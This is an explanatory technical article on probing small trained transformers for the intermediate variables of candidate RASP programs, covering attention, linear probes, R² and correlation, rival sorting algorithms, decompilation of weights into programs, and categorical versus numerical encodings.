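# Probing trained transformers for the intermediate variables of a candidate symbolic program

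## Transformers, RASP programs and probes

A transformer is a neural network that maps a sequence of symbols to another sequence of the same length. Large language models are transformers, but researchers also train very small ones on exact tasks, such as sorting a list or checking that brackets balance, where the right answer is always clear. Training sets the network's weights without producing a description of the procedure they carry out, and recovering that procedure is hard. That work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

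For an exact task, a person can write a short program that solves it and propose that program, called a *candidate program*, as an account of how the network solves it. On the way to its output, the program computes other values at each position, such as how often a token occurs or how deeply a bracket is nested. These are its *intermediate variables*. If the network works the way the program does, those values should be recoverable from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. A *probe* is a small model trained to recover one of these variables from the activations.

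### The parts of a transformer

The symbols of the input are *tokens*. In a language model a token is a word or a piece of one; in a small network trained on brackets it is a single bracket. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, by adding two learned vectors, one for the token and one for its position. (Most large models now handle position in another way, but the small ones in this literature usually follow the older design.)

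From then on the network holds one vector per position, and a stack of *layers* changes these vectors step by step. A layer has two halves, attention and a small per-position network, and each half adds its result to what is already there:

```
x'  = x  + attention(x)
x'' = x' + MLP(x')
```

Real networks also rescale the vectors before each half. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) omits this step from its formulas, and nothing below depends on it.

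Attention is the only place where information passes from one position to another. An attention *head* multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices, which gives each position a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. For its output at position i, the head takes the dot product of i's query with the key at every position j. It divides these scores by a constant c and puts them through the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the average of the values under those weights:

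```
a_ij  = exp(q_i · k_j / c) / Σ_s exp(q_i · k_s / c)
out_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j
```

Another matrix maps the result back to the length of the main vector. A layer usually has several heads in parallel. In networks that generate text from left to right, a mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions.

The per-position half, the *multilayer perceptron* or MLP, applies the same function to each position's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function (commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. With enough width, an MLP can approximate practically any function of a position's vector, but it cannot read other positions' vectors.

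Because both halves only add, the vector at a position is the sum of the initial embedding and everything that earlier layers have contributed. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the *residual stream* and emphasizes its linearity. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear map, so later layers can directly read a value stored along some direction. The stream also has no preferred coordinates, because rotating it along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it leaves the network's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect a count to be stored in any particular coordinate. Finding it requires a search over directions, which a linear probe performs.

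After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at each position into a score for every possible output token.

### RASP

Finite automata give researchers a simple abstract machine for thinking about recurrent networks, an older architecture that processes tokens one at a time. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) wanted a similar abstraction for transformers, and in *Thinking Like Transformers* they proposed a programming language called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language). A RASP program handles only sequences as long as the input and square true/false tables over pairs of positions. It has no loops whose number of iterations depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

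A program starts from two sequences: `tokens`, the input itself, and `indices`, the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. Elementwise operations build new sequences position by position, as in `indices + 1`. Anything that involves other positions takes a pair of operations. The operation `select` takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a comparison, and returns a table called a *selector*, with a row for each query and a column for each key. An entry is true where the comparison holds. With keys 0 1 2, queries 1 2 3 and the comparison "key < query", the selector is

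```
T F F
T T F
T T T
```

The operation `aggregate` then takes a selector and a sequence of values and, for each row, averages the values in the true columns. Applied to this table and the values 10 20 30, it returns 10 15 20. For a row with no true entry, it returns a default value, normally 0.

Averaging makes it awkward to count positions. A set of tutorial slides, also titled *Thinking Like Transformers*, shows that the obvious program for the length of the input fails because if every position sends a 1 and averages what it receives, the answer is always 1. The slides fix this by having position 0 send a 1 and the rest send 0. The average over n positions is then 1/n, and taking the reciprocal at each position gives n.

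RASP's `selector_width` generalises the trick to count the true entries in each row of any selector. It forces position 0 into every row, averages an indicator for position 0, inverts the result and subtracts one. It then adds one back for each row that already included position 0. Checking for those rows needs a second attention head. If the input begins with a special start token, the check is unnecessary and one head is enough.

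| RASP operation | What it gives | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| `tokens`, `indices` | the input and its positions | the initial vectors |
| elementwise operation | a new value from values at the same position | MLP |
| `select` | which positions each position draws on | a head's attention weights |
| `aggregate` | the average of the selected values | the head's weighted average |
| `selector_width` | how many positions each row selects | one or two heads, then an MLP |

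The match between RASP and transformers is loose in places. A RASP selector gives equal weight to every selected position and none to the rest, while softmax produces graded weights. Some compilers can turn a RASP program into the weights of a working transformer, and according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), these compiled networks use only all-or-nothing attention. Ordinary training does not impose this restriction. A RASP program also does not specify how a network should encode a value in a vector. For example, a network could encode a count using a separate direction for each possible value, or one direction along which the count grows.

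### Three programs worked by hand

The histogram program labels each token with the number of times it occurs in the input:

```
same  = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
count = selector_width(same)
```

On "hello", the rows for h, e and o each have one true entry and the rows for the two l's have two, so `count` is 1 1 2 2 1. The row for the first l is true at positions 2 and 3. Adding position 0 makes three selected positions, so the average is 1/3. The attention head outputs this 1/3, and the MLP then inverts it to get 3 and subtracts one to get 2.

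Here the count is also the output. In the double histogram, a longer program by Weiss and colleagues, the count is an intermediate variable, and the output for each token is the number of distinct tokens that share its frequency. For "hello" the output is 3 3 1 1 3, because h, e and o each occur once and only l occurs twice.

Sorting takes two rounds of attention:

```
smaller = select(tokens, tokens, <)
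          or (select(tokens, tokens, ==) and select(indices, indices, <))
target  = selector_width(smaller)
output  = aggregate(select(target, indices, ==), tokens)
```

A token's place in the sorted list equals the number of tokens smaller than it. In the input 3 1 2, the 3 has two smaller tokens, the 1 has none and the 2 has one, so `target` is 2 0 1. In the second round, each position selects the token whose `target` equals that position, so position 0 receives the 1, position 1 the 2 and position 2 the 3.

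The second half of `smaller` breaks ties by order of appearance. For the input 2 1 2, the targets are 1 0 2. Without the tie-break, both 2's would have target 1, and position 2 of the output would select nothing.

The depth program is for brackets. It counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position and subtracts:

```
before = select(indices, indices, <=)
opens  = (indices + 1) * aggregate(before, 1 if tokens == "(" else 0)
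closes = (indices + 1) * aggregate(before, 1 if tokens == ")" else 0)
depth  = opens - closes
```

For the input `(())`, the share of opening brackets so far is 1, 1, 2/3, 1/2. Multiplying these by the positions 1, 2, 3, 4 gives `opens` = 1 2 2 2. The same steps for closing brackets give `closes` = 0 0 1 2, so `depth`, the difference, is 1 2 1 0. Both averages use the same selector, so a single head can compute both.

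The verdict on each prefix then depends on its depth. If the depth has never been negative, a depth of 0 means that the brackets so far balance, and a positive depth means that more closing brackets could still balance them. Checking for earlier negative depths needs another round of attention. The check is necessary because a string such as `())(` has depths 1, 0, −1, 0, and the final 0 is misleading because the third bracket has no matching opening bracket.

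### Linear probes and their scores

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced probes under that name for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. The researcher freezes the network, runs it on many inputs and records the vector h at some layer and position. Each vector also needs a label, the value that the probe should predict, which the researcher must choose. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) lists this as a limitation, since probing mainly helps those who already expect some property to matter. With a candidate program, the expected properties are the program's variables, so the researcher runs the program on the same input and uses the value of `count`, `target` or `depth` at the same position as the label.

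A linear probe for a variable with K possible classes computes

```
p = softmax(W h + b)
```

where W is a matrix with K rows, b is a list of K numbers, and p holds a probability for each class. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p for the correct class. This is a convex problem, with no inferior local minimum to get stuck in. A linear probe for a number is simpler still:

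```
ŷ = w · h + b
```

with w and b chosen to minimise the average squared difference between the prediction ŷ and the true value y. In both cases the probe does nothing beyond weighted sums, apart from the softmax that turns scores into probabilities.

A probe with many weights can memorise its training data, which would make its accuracy on that data meaningless. Researchers therefore measure *held-out accuracy*, the fraction of examples not used in training for which the probe's most probable class is correct. This needs to be compared with the *chance level*, the accuracy of guessing without access to the activations. The chance level is 1/K for K equally common classes, but the values of program variables are rarely equally common. In "hello", three of the five counts are 1, so a probe that always answers "1" is right 60 per cent of the time on that word.

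For numbers the usual score is R², which compares the probe's squared errors with those of a constant guess at the mean ȳ of the true values:

```
R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²
```

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does only as well as always predicting the mean scores 0. Despite the notation, R² is not in general a square, and it can be negative. For example, if the true depths are 1 2 1 0 and the probe predicts 3 4 3 2, the mean is 1 and its errors are 0, 1, 0 and 1, so its total squared error is 2. The probe is off by 2 everywhere, so its total squared error is 16, and R² = 1 − 16/2 = −7. R² cannot be negative on the data used to fit the probe, because the fit could always have predicted the mean instead. It can easily be negative on held-out inputs of a different kind, such as longer sequences.

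The probe in this example has nonetheless tracked every rise and fall in the depth, and *Pearson correlation* captures that:

```
r = Σ(y − ȳ)(ŷ − m) / √( Σ(y − ȳ)² · Σ(ŷ − m)² )
```

where m is the mean of the predictions. It runs from −1 to 1 and ignores any constant offset or positive rescaling, so the answers 3 4 3 2 earn r = 1. So do 1, 1.5, 1, 0.5, which have the right shape at half the size and an R² of 0.75. A high r with a poor R² means that something in the activations rises and falls with the variable, but that the probe's scale or zero point is wrong for these inputs.

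### The same outputs by different routes

Suppose a trained network and the program above both sort every test list correctly. Their outputs alone cannot show whether they work the same way internally, because there are many ways to sort.

Weiss and colleagues saw this in their own experiments. Their sorting program needs two layers, and transformers of that size averaged 99.8 per cent accuracy on held-out lists. One-layer transformers should have done worse, but they reached 99.0 per cent, and 99.9 per cent with a second head. Their attention was spread fairly evenly over the whole input, which suggested that they sort by counting. With an alphabet of only 100 symbols, one layer of attention can count how often each symbol occurs, and each output position can then work out independently which symbol belongs there. A network that sorts this way does not need to compute each symbol's target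 position, which for the input 3 1 2 would be 2 0 1. The evidence for counting is limited to an inspection of attention patterns, but the one-layer results are strong evidence that these networks do not use the two-layer program.

The attention patterns of the trained networks closely resembled the RASP solutions for reversing a string and for histograms with a start token, but not for sorting or the bracket tasks. When training included a penalty for departing from the program's attention patterns, however, networks learned to sort with roughly those patterns, at 99.0 per cent accuracy. A transformer can therefore follow the program, but ordinary training may well produce a different solution.

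In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrote a trained transformer's weights as a very long RASP-like program, then pruned it for as long as it still matched the network's predictions on at least 90 per cent of inputs. Among the tasks where some network handled inputs longer than those in training, this worked for networks trained on all eight algorithmic tasks and nine of the fourteen formal languages (sets of strings with exact membership rules). It failed wherever the networks could not handle the longer inputs.

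One of the resulting programs sorts in a third way. The network writes the sorted list after the input, one token at a time, and at each step it attends most to the tokens just larger than the current one. It writes the smallest of these next, without counting how many tokens are smaller. Another program, for brackets nested at most four deep, is closer to the one above. Attention collects the relative frequencies of opening and closing brackets, and the MLP compares them to decide which symbols may come next, but no variable in the program holds the depth as a number.

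Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2024) conjecture in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* that transformers tend to learn a solution that works at every length if a short program for it exists in RASP-L, their restricted version of RASP for networks that process text from left to right. If they are right, a short RASP-L program is a natural first guess at what a network does when it handles inputs longer than those it was trained on. *Identifying latent algorithms in Transformers via RASP* tests such guesses by training probes to predict the program's intermediate values from the network's activations, and linear probes succeed for several algorithms. Even when a probe succeeds, the network's output may not depend on the value it predicts.

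## What a candidate program predicts about a network's activations

To test a candidate program with probes, a researcher has to work out what each of its variables implies about the network's activations. This requires four facts about each variable, all of which follow from the program: the positions where it has a value, the variables it depends on, the earliest layer at which it can exist, and its correct value on any input.

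### From program to labels

The double histogram has two intermediate variables, which makes it a fuller example than the plain histogram. With slightly changed names, the program by Weiss and colleagues for inputs that begin with a start token is

```
same   = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
count  = selector_width(same)
first  = not has_prev(tokens)
peers  = select(count, count, ==) and select(first, True, ==)
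output = selector_width(peers)
```

`has_prev` checks whether the same token occurs earlier, so `first` is true only where a token appears for the first time. Without `first`, the program would count the two l's in "hello" as two tokens of frequency 2 instead of one.

The selectors `same` and `peers` are tables over pairs of positions, so they predict attention weights. The other three variables have one value per position, and a probe can look for that value in the position's vector. To place them in layers, Weiss and colleagues turn each aggregation into an attention head, which must come later than everything it takes as input. Each elementwise operation goes into the MLP of the earliest layer that already holds its inputs. Counting needs one round of attention, and the MLP of the same layer finishes the job. The head for `peers` compares counts, so it has to wait for the second layer.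 For the input "hello" the predictions are:

| Variable | Depends on | Earliest place | Values at h, e, l, l, o |
|---|---|---|---|
| `count` | `tokens` | MLP of layer 1 | 1 1 2 2 1 |
| `first` | `tokens`, `indices` | MLP of layer 1 | T T T F T |
| `output` | `count`, `first` | MLP of layer 2 | 3 3 1 1 3 |

The last column holds the labels for the probes. The dependencies also predict the effects of interventions. Changing the network's version of `count` should change its output, while changing its version of `first` should not affect `count`.

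The program also makes a finer prediction inside layer 1. The attention head outputs only the fraction 1/(count + 1), which the MLP inverts. Counts of 1, 2 and 3 become 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and no straight line maps those fractions back to 1, 2 and 3. If the network follows the program closely, a linear probe for the numerical count should therefore be more accurate after the MLP than before it.

Zhou and colleagues point out that networks that generate text from left to right need a causal version of RASP, in which no position uses information from later positions. The probe's labels must follow the same restriction. In such a network, `count` for "hello" is 1 1 1 2 1, because the second l has not yet appeared at the position of the first. If the researcher used the labels 1 1 2 2 1 instead, the probe would do badly at the first l whatever algorithm the network had learned.

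### Why the layer is a loose prediction

The earliest layer is a bound for one particular program. A trained network with layers to spare can compute a variable later than that, and it can finish earlier if some other program needs fewer rounds of attention.

A program specifies what a network computes but not which heads and layers do it, so the network can compute a variable late. Huang and colleagues give a clear example. They extracted programs from a one-layer and a four-layer network that both find the most frequent character in a string, and the two programs were equivalent, each three lines long. They also trained ten copies of one network for this task from different random starting points. After pruning, the ten copies had seven different wiring diagrams but the same program.

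Hand-written programs can also contain more steps than the task requires. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* reports that the rules of thumb compilers use to assign operations to layers often produce more layers than necessary. Weiss and colleagues tested how tight their bounds were by training networks with one layer fewer than each program called for. Average accuracy fell from 99.9 to 23.1 per cent on reversing a string and from 99.0 to 40.5 on the double histogram. It fell only from 99.3 to 96.9 on prefixes with one kind of bracket, and hardly at all on sorting, as already described. The number of layers in the program is therefore a much stronger prediction for reversal than for sorting.

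Even a network of the predicted size may compute a variable differently from the program. The reversal program computes the length of the input by attending evenly to every position, then uses the length to find the mirror-image position. In the trained network, the second-layer head matched the program's selector exactly, but the first-layer head attended more to the last position. The second layer still needs the length, so a probe for it would presumably succeed even though the program is wrong about how the network computes it.

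Only attention moves information between positions, so a variable that depends on other tokens cannot be present in the initial vectors. A probe may still guess it from the token alone, as when a number's size hints at its place in a sorted list. The residual stream also tends to keep what layers add to it, so a variable found in layer 3 may have been computed by an earlier layer. It therefore makes sense to probe every layer and look at where accuracy first rises and in what order the variables appear.

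Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, tested a prediction about order for an algorithm that is not a RASP program. Parley generated sentences from an artificial grammar in which hidden symbols expand, level by level, into two or three further symbols until only tokens remain, and trained transformers to predict the last token of a sentence. The best possible method is the *inside–outside algorithm*. It works upward from the tokens, computing how probable each stretch of the sentence is under each hidden symbol, and then back down, using the surrounding context to correct those probabilities.

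If a network uses a similar algorithm, symbols close to the tokens should appear in early layers and more abstract ones later, followed by a phase that refines the prediction. Parley's probes showed this arrangement in the trained networks, with the most abstract symbols in the middle layers. Early in training, the networks used only statistics of two or three neighbouring tokens, and only the first few layers took part. The order of symbols across layers fits the algorithm, but any method that builds large units out of small ones would look much the same in the first half of the network.

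### Rival programs for sorting

*Identifying latent algorithms in Transformers via RASP* is the most direct application of this procedure to RASP. It covers tasks on which transformers also succeed on inputs unlike their training data. Its linear probes succeeded for several algorithms, and interventions showed that the subspaces the probes use are crucial for high accuracy. This is good evidence that those networks hold the program's intermediate values and depend on them. It doesn't settle whether they run the RASP-L program, since other programs for the same task may compute the same values.

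Any function can be computed by many programs, and a variable that they all share cannot help to choose between them. The textbook sorting program, for example, has two versions. Weiss and colleagues break ties with a combined selector. The RASP compiler described in *Tracr* (2023) does not support that selector, so for lists with repeats, its version adds a small multiple of each token's index to the token and sorts the adjusted numbers. With a multiple of 0.1, the list 2 1 2 becomes 2.0 1.1 2.2. Both versions give the target positions 1 0 2, so a probe for `target` cannot tell them apart, but a probe for the adjusted numbers might.

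The sorting program that Huang and colleagues extracted from a trained network differs more deeply, because it has no target positions. At each step, it looks for the next larger number. The network has one layer with one head, whose scores depend only on the current token and the token it might attend to. The head outputs a weighted histogram of the larger tokens, and the MLP sharpens this into a single choice. At the separator that ends the input list, the head attends most to the smallest number. After the largest number, there is nothing larger, so the scores are nearly equal, the attention spreads out, and the MLP turns the diffuse histogram into an end marker.

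To see which variables could separate this program from the textbook one, it helps to write out their values. For the list 3 1 2, with a bar for the separator, the full sequence is 3 1 2 | 1 2 3:

| Token at this position | 3 | 1 | 2 | \| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target position of the token | 2 | 0 | 1 | – | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Smaller list tokens seen before it | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | – | – | – |
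| Next larger token in the list | – | – | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | end |
| Tokens written since the separator | – | – | – | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The next larger token is useless as a test because it is the correct output, so any network that sorts correctly must compute it by the last layer. The target position is also useless in the right half of the table, where it is always one less than the number of tokens written so far. A network that only tracks its place in the output would pass a probe for it there.

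In the left half, the target position would be informative, but a network that works from left to right cannot compute it there. When the network processes the 3, it does not yet have access to the 1 and the 2. At most, it can compute the second row of the table, which is 0 0 1 instead of 2 0 1. The textbook program needs the full target positions at the input tokens in its second round of attention, so no left-to-right network can run it as written. The extracted program's network also has only one layer, which allows only one round of attention. The mask and the depth therefore each rule out the textbook program for this network, and probing for target positions would not add any evidence.

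Probing is more informative in networks without a mask, such as the sorters of Weiss and colleagues, where every position can attend to the whole list. Such a network could run the textbook program, or it could sort by counting, which needs only the number of times each symbol occurs. Only the textbook program computes the target position of each token. However, a probe could calculate the target position of the token 3 from the counting program's variables by adding the counts of all symbols smaller than 3. Which counts to add depends on the token, so a linear probe cannot do this exactly. A more flexible probe can, and would then find target positions in a network that never computes them.

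A variable is therefore useful for choosing between programs only if just one of them computes it and the probe can't predict it from information that every solution must hold at that position, such as the token, the index or the answer. Careful choice of inputs helps with the second condition. For example, if every test list contains the number 50, but it is third-smallest in some lists and ninth-smallest in others, the probe can't predict its rank from the token's value alone.

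Even this may not be enough to tell some rival programs apart. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) found two programs that both look for the next larger token. They trained two-layer networks, with one head per layer and no position vectors, to sort lists of 16 distinct numbers. All the networks they compared sorted such lists perfectly. When they removed the second attention layer, some networks still sorted perfectly, while the accuracy of the others fell to almost zero. The networks differed only in their random starting weights.

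In the networks that don't need the second head, which Gatmiry and colleagues call *single-stage*, the first head spreads its attention over about 3.6 candidate numbers on average. The network is sometimes right even when the number with the most attention is wrong, so the researchers suggest that the MLPs choose among the candidates. In *two-stage* networks, the first head seems to supply an upper bound, and the second head searches between the current number and that bound. To check this, they fixed the current number at 250 and forced the first head to attend to various larger numbers. The second head usually attended most to a number between 250 and the chosen number. That number rose with the chosen number until it levelled off at around 300.

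Two-stage networks sorted much longer lists almost perfectly, while single-stage networks did not and failed even on short lists of consecutive integers. A probe for the next larger number would succeed on both kinds of network. A probe for the upper bound might as well, because a single-stage head also attends to numbers somewhat above the current one. The two programs differ in how the second head uses that information, and removing the head made this difference clear. Networks can also learn rival programs for other tasks. Gatmiry and colleagues recount earlier work in which networks trained on modular addition learned one of two algorithms, Clock or Pizza, depending on details of the architecture.

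### Extracting a program from the weights

Researchers who write candidate programs by hand can test only the ones they think of. Huang and colleagues avoid this limitation by starting from the network.

The first step of their method, translating the weights into a program, relies on the fact that attention scores are products of sums. In a one-layer network, the vector at position i is E t_i + P p_i. Here t_i is a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the token, p_i does the same for the position, and the matrices E and P hold the learned vectors. With Q and K as the head's query and key matrices, the score between positions i and j expands into four terms:

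```
(E t_i + P p_i)ᵀ QᵀK (E t_j + P p_j)
  = t_iᵀ (EᵀQᵀK E) t_j  +  t_iᵀ (EᵀQᵀK P) p_j
  + p_iᵀ (PᵀQᵀK E) t_j  +  p_iᵀ (PᵀQᵀK P) p_j
```

Each term becomes a `select` line. The matrix in the first term has a row and a column for every token, so a person can read it directly. In the sorting network, the entry in row 9 and column 10 is how strongly a 9 attends to a 10. The head's output becomes two `aggregate` lines, one averaging the tokens and the other the positions. The MLP becomes an elementwise operation. Unlike ordinary RASP, this dialect uses softmax weights, so it can reproduce real attention exactly. With one layer and one head, the whole program has 13 lines.

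Each additional head makes a new copy of every variable that exists before its layer, so the program grows exponentially with depth. For finding the most frequent character, the one-layer network with four heads became a program of 56 lines, and the four-layer network became one of 16,201,616 lines.

Pruning then removes whatever the output does not depend on. Every connection gets a gate, and closing the gate replaces the value passing through it with a learned constant that carries no information about the input. Training adjusts the gates to keep the pruned network's output probabilities close to the original's while leaving as few gates open as possible. Because the full program is too long to write out, the method first prunes whole connections between heads and MLPs, then individual paths through them. Finally, it tries to replace the remaining matrices and MLPs with simple operations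 from a library, such as "attend to the same token". This worked for about a third of the `select` lines and a fifth of the MLPs in the published programs, and the researchers interpreted the rest by inspection.

The chosen program is the shortest one that agrees with the network on enough inputs to pass the 90 per cent threshold. The two agree on an input if they have the same most probable token at every position that counted in training, so one wrong token in a long sorted list makes the whole list a mismatch. The networks were trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens, while the comparison covers inputs of up to 150.

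On six tasks, no network handled the longer inputs and the method found no program: parity, binary addition, copying strings with repeats, and three of the formal languages. For sorting, all ten networks trained from different starting points yielded a program. There were only two distinct programs among them, and corresponding matrices had an average correlation of 0.96. The published sorting program matches its network on 95 per cent of inputs after pruning and on 90 per cent after the final simplification.

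The link between handling longer inputs and having a short program is strong but not exact. Of ten networks trained to find the majority in three interleaved strings, none reached 90 per cent accuracy on the longest inputs, but the method found programs for two. The test is also harder to pass for networks that fail at longer lengths, because a program has to reproduce their mistakes there. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated it for six such networks using only the lengths on which these did well, and the method found programs for three. It found none for the other three, which suggests that their correct answers on short inputs come from something more complicated than a short program.

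### What the linearity theorem covers

Huang and colleagues also prove a theorem that seems, at first sight, to promise success for linear probes. For any transformer of the GPT-2 type (the early language model whose design their small networks follow), the residual stream at every layer is a linear function of the translated program's variables:

```
x_i = Σ_v C_v v(i)
```

The sum runs over all the program's variables v up to that layer, and the matrices C_v come from the network's weights.

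The theorem assumes that *layer normalisation*, the rescaling that real networks apply before each half of a layer, is effectively linear. Normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The division is not linear because the standard deviation changes from input to input, so the theorem assumes that a constant can replace it without changing the network's output. Huang and colleagues train these constants and check whether the network still gives the same answers on 90 per cent of inputs. In their main comparison, the replacement passed this test for every algorithmic network that handled longer inputs. It failed for the five formal languages on which networks handled longer inputs but yielded no program. In those networks, normalisation is evidently part of the computation.

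Even where the assumption holds, the theorem does not apply to the variables of a hand-written program. It applies to those of the translated program, which are the tokens, the positions, averages of these along each path through the attention heads, and the raw output of each MLP. The fraction of opening brackets so far can be one of these variables if a head happens to average evenly, as in the decompiled program for brackets nested up to four deep. A count or a target position usually cannot, because the RASP program computes it by inverting a fraction in an MLP. The translated program includes only that MLP's raw output, a vector as long as the residual stream. The equation holds however the MLP encodes the count in that vector, and even if the MLP does not compute the count. It would also hold for an untrained network that met the assumption, so it is not evidence that a network has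 learned any particular algorithm.

The theorem builds the residual stream from the variables, whereas a probe has to recover a variable from the stream. Recovery may be impossible when the variables have more entries in total than the stream's vectors. The sorting network's vectors have 256 entries, and its vocabulary contains 150 numbers besides the special tokens. The current token and the weighted histogram of larger tokens together take up at least 300 entries, so no linear map can recover both exactly for every possible combination of values.

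## Categorical and numerical encodings of a variable

RASP does not specify how to encode a variable, but a compiler has to choose an encoding. The compiler in *Tracr* requires the programmer to mark each variable as categorical or numerical, and it encodes the two types differently in the residual stream.

A categorical variable gets one direction for each value it can take. The activation is 1 along the direction for the current value and 0 along the others, a pattern called a *one-hot* vector. A numerical variable gets a single direction, and the activation along it is the value itself. For a count from 0 to 4, the two layouts are

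| Count | Categorical | Numerical |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 0 1 0 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 0 0 1 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 0 0 0 1 | 4 |

The compiler can give each value its own direction because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are fixed, so it can list every possible value in advance. Each variable also keeps its own directions, orthogonal to those of every other variable, through all the layers, whereas trained networks are less neatly organized. One example program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Its compiled network has vectors with 14 entries, of which 12 hold the initial embedding, one marks whether the current token is an x, and one holds the fraction.

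### Which operations suit which encoding

If the query and key of an attention head are both one-hot, the matrix between them is a table with a row for each query value and a column for each key value. The head can make any comparison, because a 1 in the table marks each pair that should match. By default, Tracr multiplies the scores by 100, so the softmax gives almost all the weight to the matches and divides it equally among them.

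With a numerical query a and a numerical key b, the attention score is a constant times ab. A query of 2 gives the keys 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 scores in the ratio 0 : 2 : 4 : 6 : 8. If the constant is positive, the largest key gets the highest score for any positive query, even when a smaller key equals the query. For this reason, Tracr accepts only categorical keys and queries. A trained network could give the matching key the highest score by also storing b² along a second direction, since ab − b²/2 is largest where b equals a, but the encoding would then no longer be a single number.

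Table lookups in an MLP are also simpler with a categorical encoding. Each one-hot direction can trigger its own row of the table, so the function can be as irregular as the program requires. For a numerical input, Tracr's MLPs must divide the number line into intervals around the possible values and then assign an output to each interval.

The average of 1 and 3 is 2 in the numerical encoding, but in the categorical encoding it is 0 ½ 0 ½ 0, which is not the code for any count. Tracr therefore lets a head copy categorical values only if it never attends to more than one token. The mixture may still be useful to a trained network because it is a histogram, which distinguishes a 1 and a 3 from two 2's, while the numerical average does not. The sorting network that Huang and colleagues decompiled relies on such a histogram.

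A program often needs both encodings. In the sorting program, the first attention head produces a fraction, which is numerical. The MLP turns this fraction into a one-hot `target`, and the second head matches `target` against the positions.

### Probes that read both

It would be convenient if a regression probe detected numerical variables and a softmax probe detected categorical ones, but each can read the other's encoding without error. A regression probe with the weights 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 gives exactly 3 for the one-hot vector 0 0 0 1 0, and it is equally exact for the other counts. In the opposite direction, a softmax probe can read a single number x if the score for class k is

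```
k x − k²/2  =  x²/2 − (x − k)²/2
```

The term x²/2 is the same for every class, so the integer nearest to x has the highest score. For x = 3, the five scores are 0, 2.5, 4, 4.5 and 4. The probe predicts 3 correctly, but with a probability of only 42 per cent. Multiplying all the scores by 20 raises this above 99.9 per cent, and training with cross-entropy moves the weights in that direction.

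A softmax probe can read the variable whenever the activations for each value cluster tightly around a point of their own, however those points are arranged. If μ_k is the average activation for value k, a probe that scores each value by μ_k · x − |μ_k|²/2 always gives the highest score to the value whose average is nearest to x.

The prediction that a probe for `count` should improve at the MLP of layer 1 is therefore reliable only for a regression probe. A softmax probe may show no change, because it can already classify the fractions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 perfectly before the MLP, at least if there is little noise.

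### Tests that separate them

A researcher can tell the encodings apart by training a linear probe to answer a yes/no question about one value, such as whether the count is 3. On a one-hot vector, the probe needs only to check the direction for 3. On a number line, the probe has a single threshold, so it cannot accept 3 while rejecting both 2 and 4. The test data affects how clearly accuracy separates the two cases. If all five counts are equally common, a probe that always answers "no" is right 80 per cent of the time. If half the examples are 3's and the rest are split equally between 2's and 4's, the best threshold on a number line reaches 75 per cent, against 100 per cent for one-hot. Success rules out a number line, but it does not establish a one-hot code, because the probe would also succeed if the counts were encoded as points on a circle.

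Training on small values and testing on large ones has the opposite result. Suppose a regression probe is trained only on counts of 0, 1 and 2. On a numerical encoding, it learns the right slope and predicts 3 and 4 correctly. On a one-hot encoding, the directions for 3 and 4 are always zero during training, so the data don't constrain their weights. The exact fit with the smallest weights has a constant term of 1 and weights −1, 0, 1, 0, 0, so it predicts 1 for both new counts. On a test set of one 3 and one 4, its R² is −25. A softmax probe can't be tested this way because it has no class for values absent from its training data.

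A third approach, which needs no probe, is to average the activations for each value and use principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, to see how many dimensions the averages span. For K values, a one-hot code spans K − 1 dimensions with equal variance, and a numerical code spans one. Averaging removes variation unrelated to the count but keeps variation correlated with it. For instance, larger counts tend to occur later in the input, so the encoding of position can add dimensions unless the inputs are balanced for position.

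An experiment in *Tracr* shows why a variable's encoding needs a separate test. The researchers compiled a sorting program into a transformer, then compressed its residual stream with a learned matrix, keeping the other weights frozen. They trained the matrix to reproduce the final output and the output of every layer. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the originals stayed around 0.8. The difference came from the target position (`target`), which was one-hot in the compiled network and seemed to occupy a single dimension in the compressed one. If so, compression had changed the variable's encoding but not the program, and a researcher who looked only for a one-hot `target` would have rejected the right program.

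### Frequencies and counts

Attention weights add up to 1, so a head that detects x's in the input returns their share, not their number. For the input x a c x, the program that computes the share of x's so far gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, while the counts are 1, 1, 1, 2. The share is 1/2 at both the second and fourth positions, but the counts there are 1 and 2, so no function of the share alone can recover the count.

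To encode a count as a number, the network needs a reference for scale. It can use the sequence length, as the depth program does, or the start token, which gets attention weight 1/(1 + w) in `selector_width` when the count is w.

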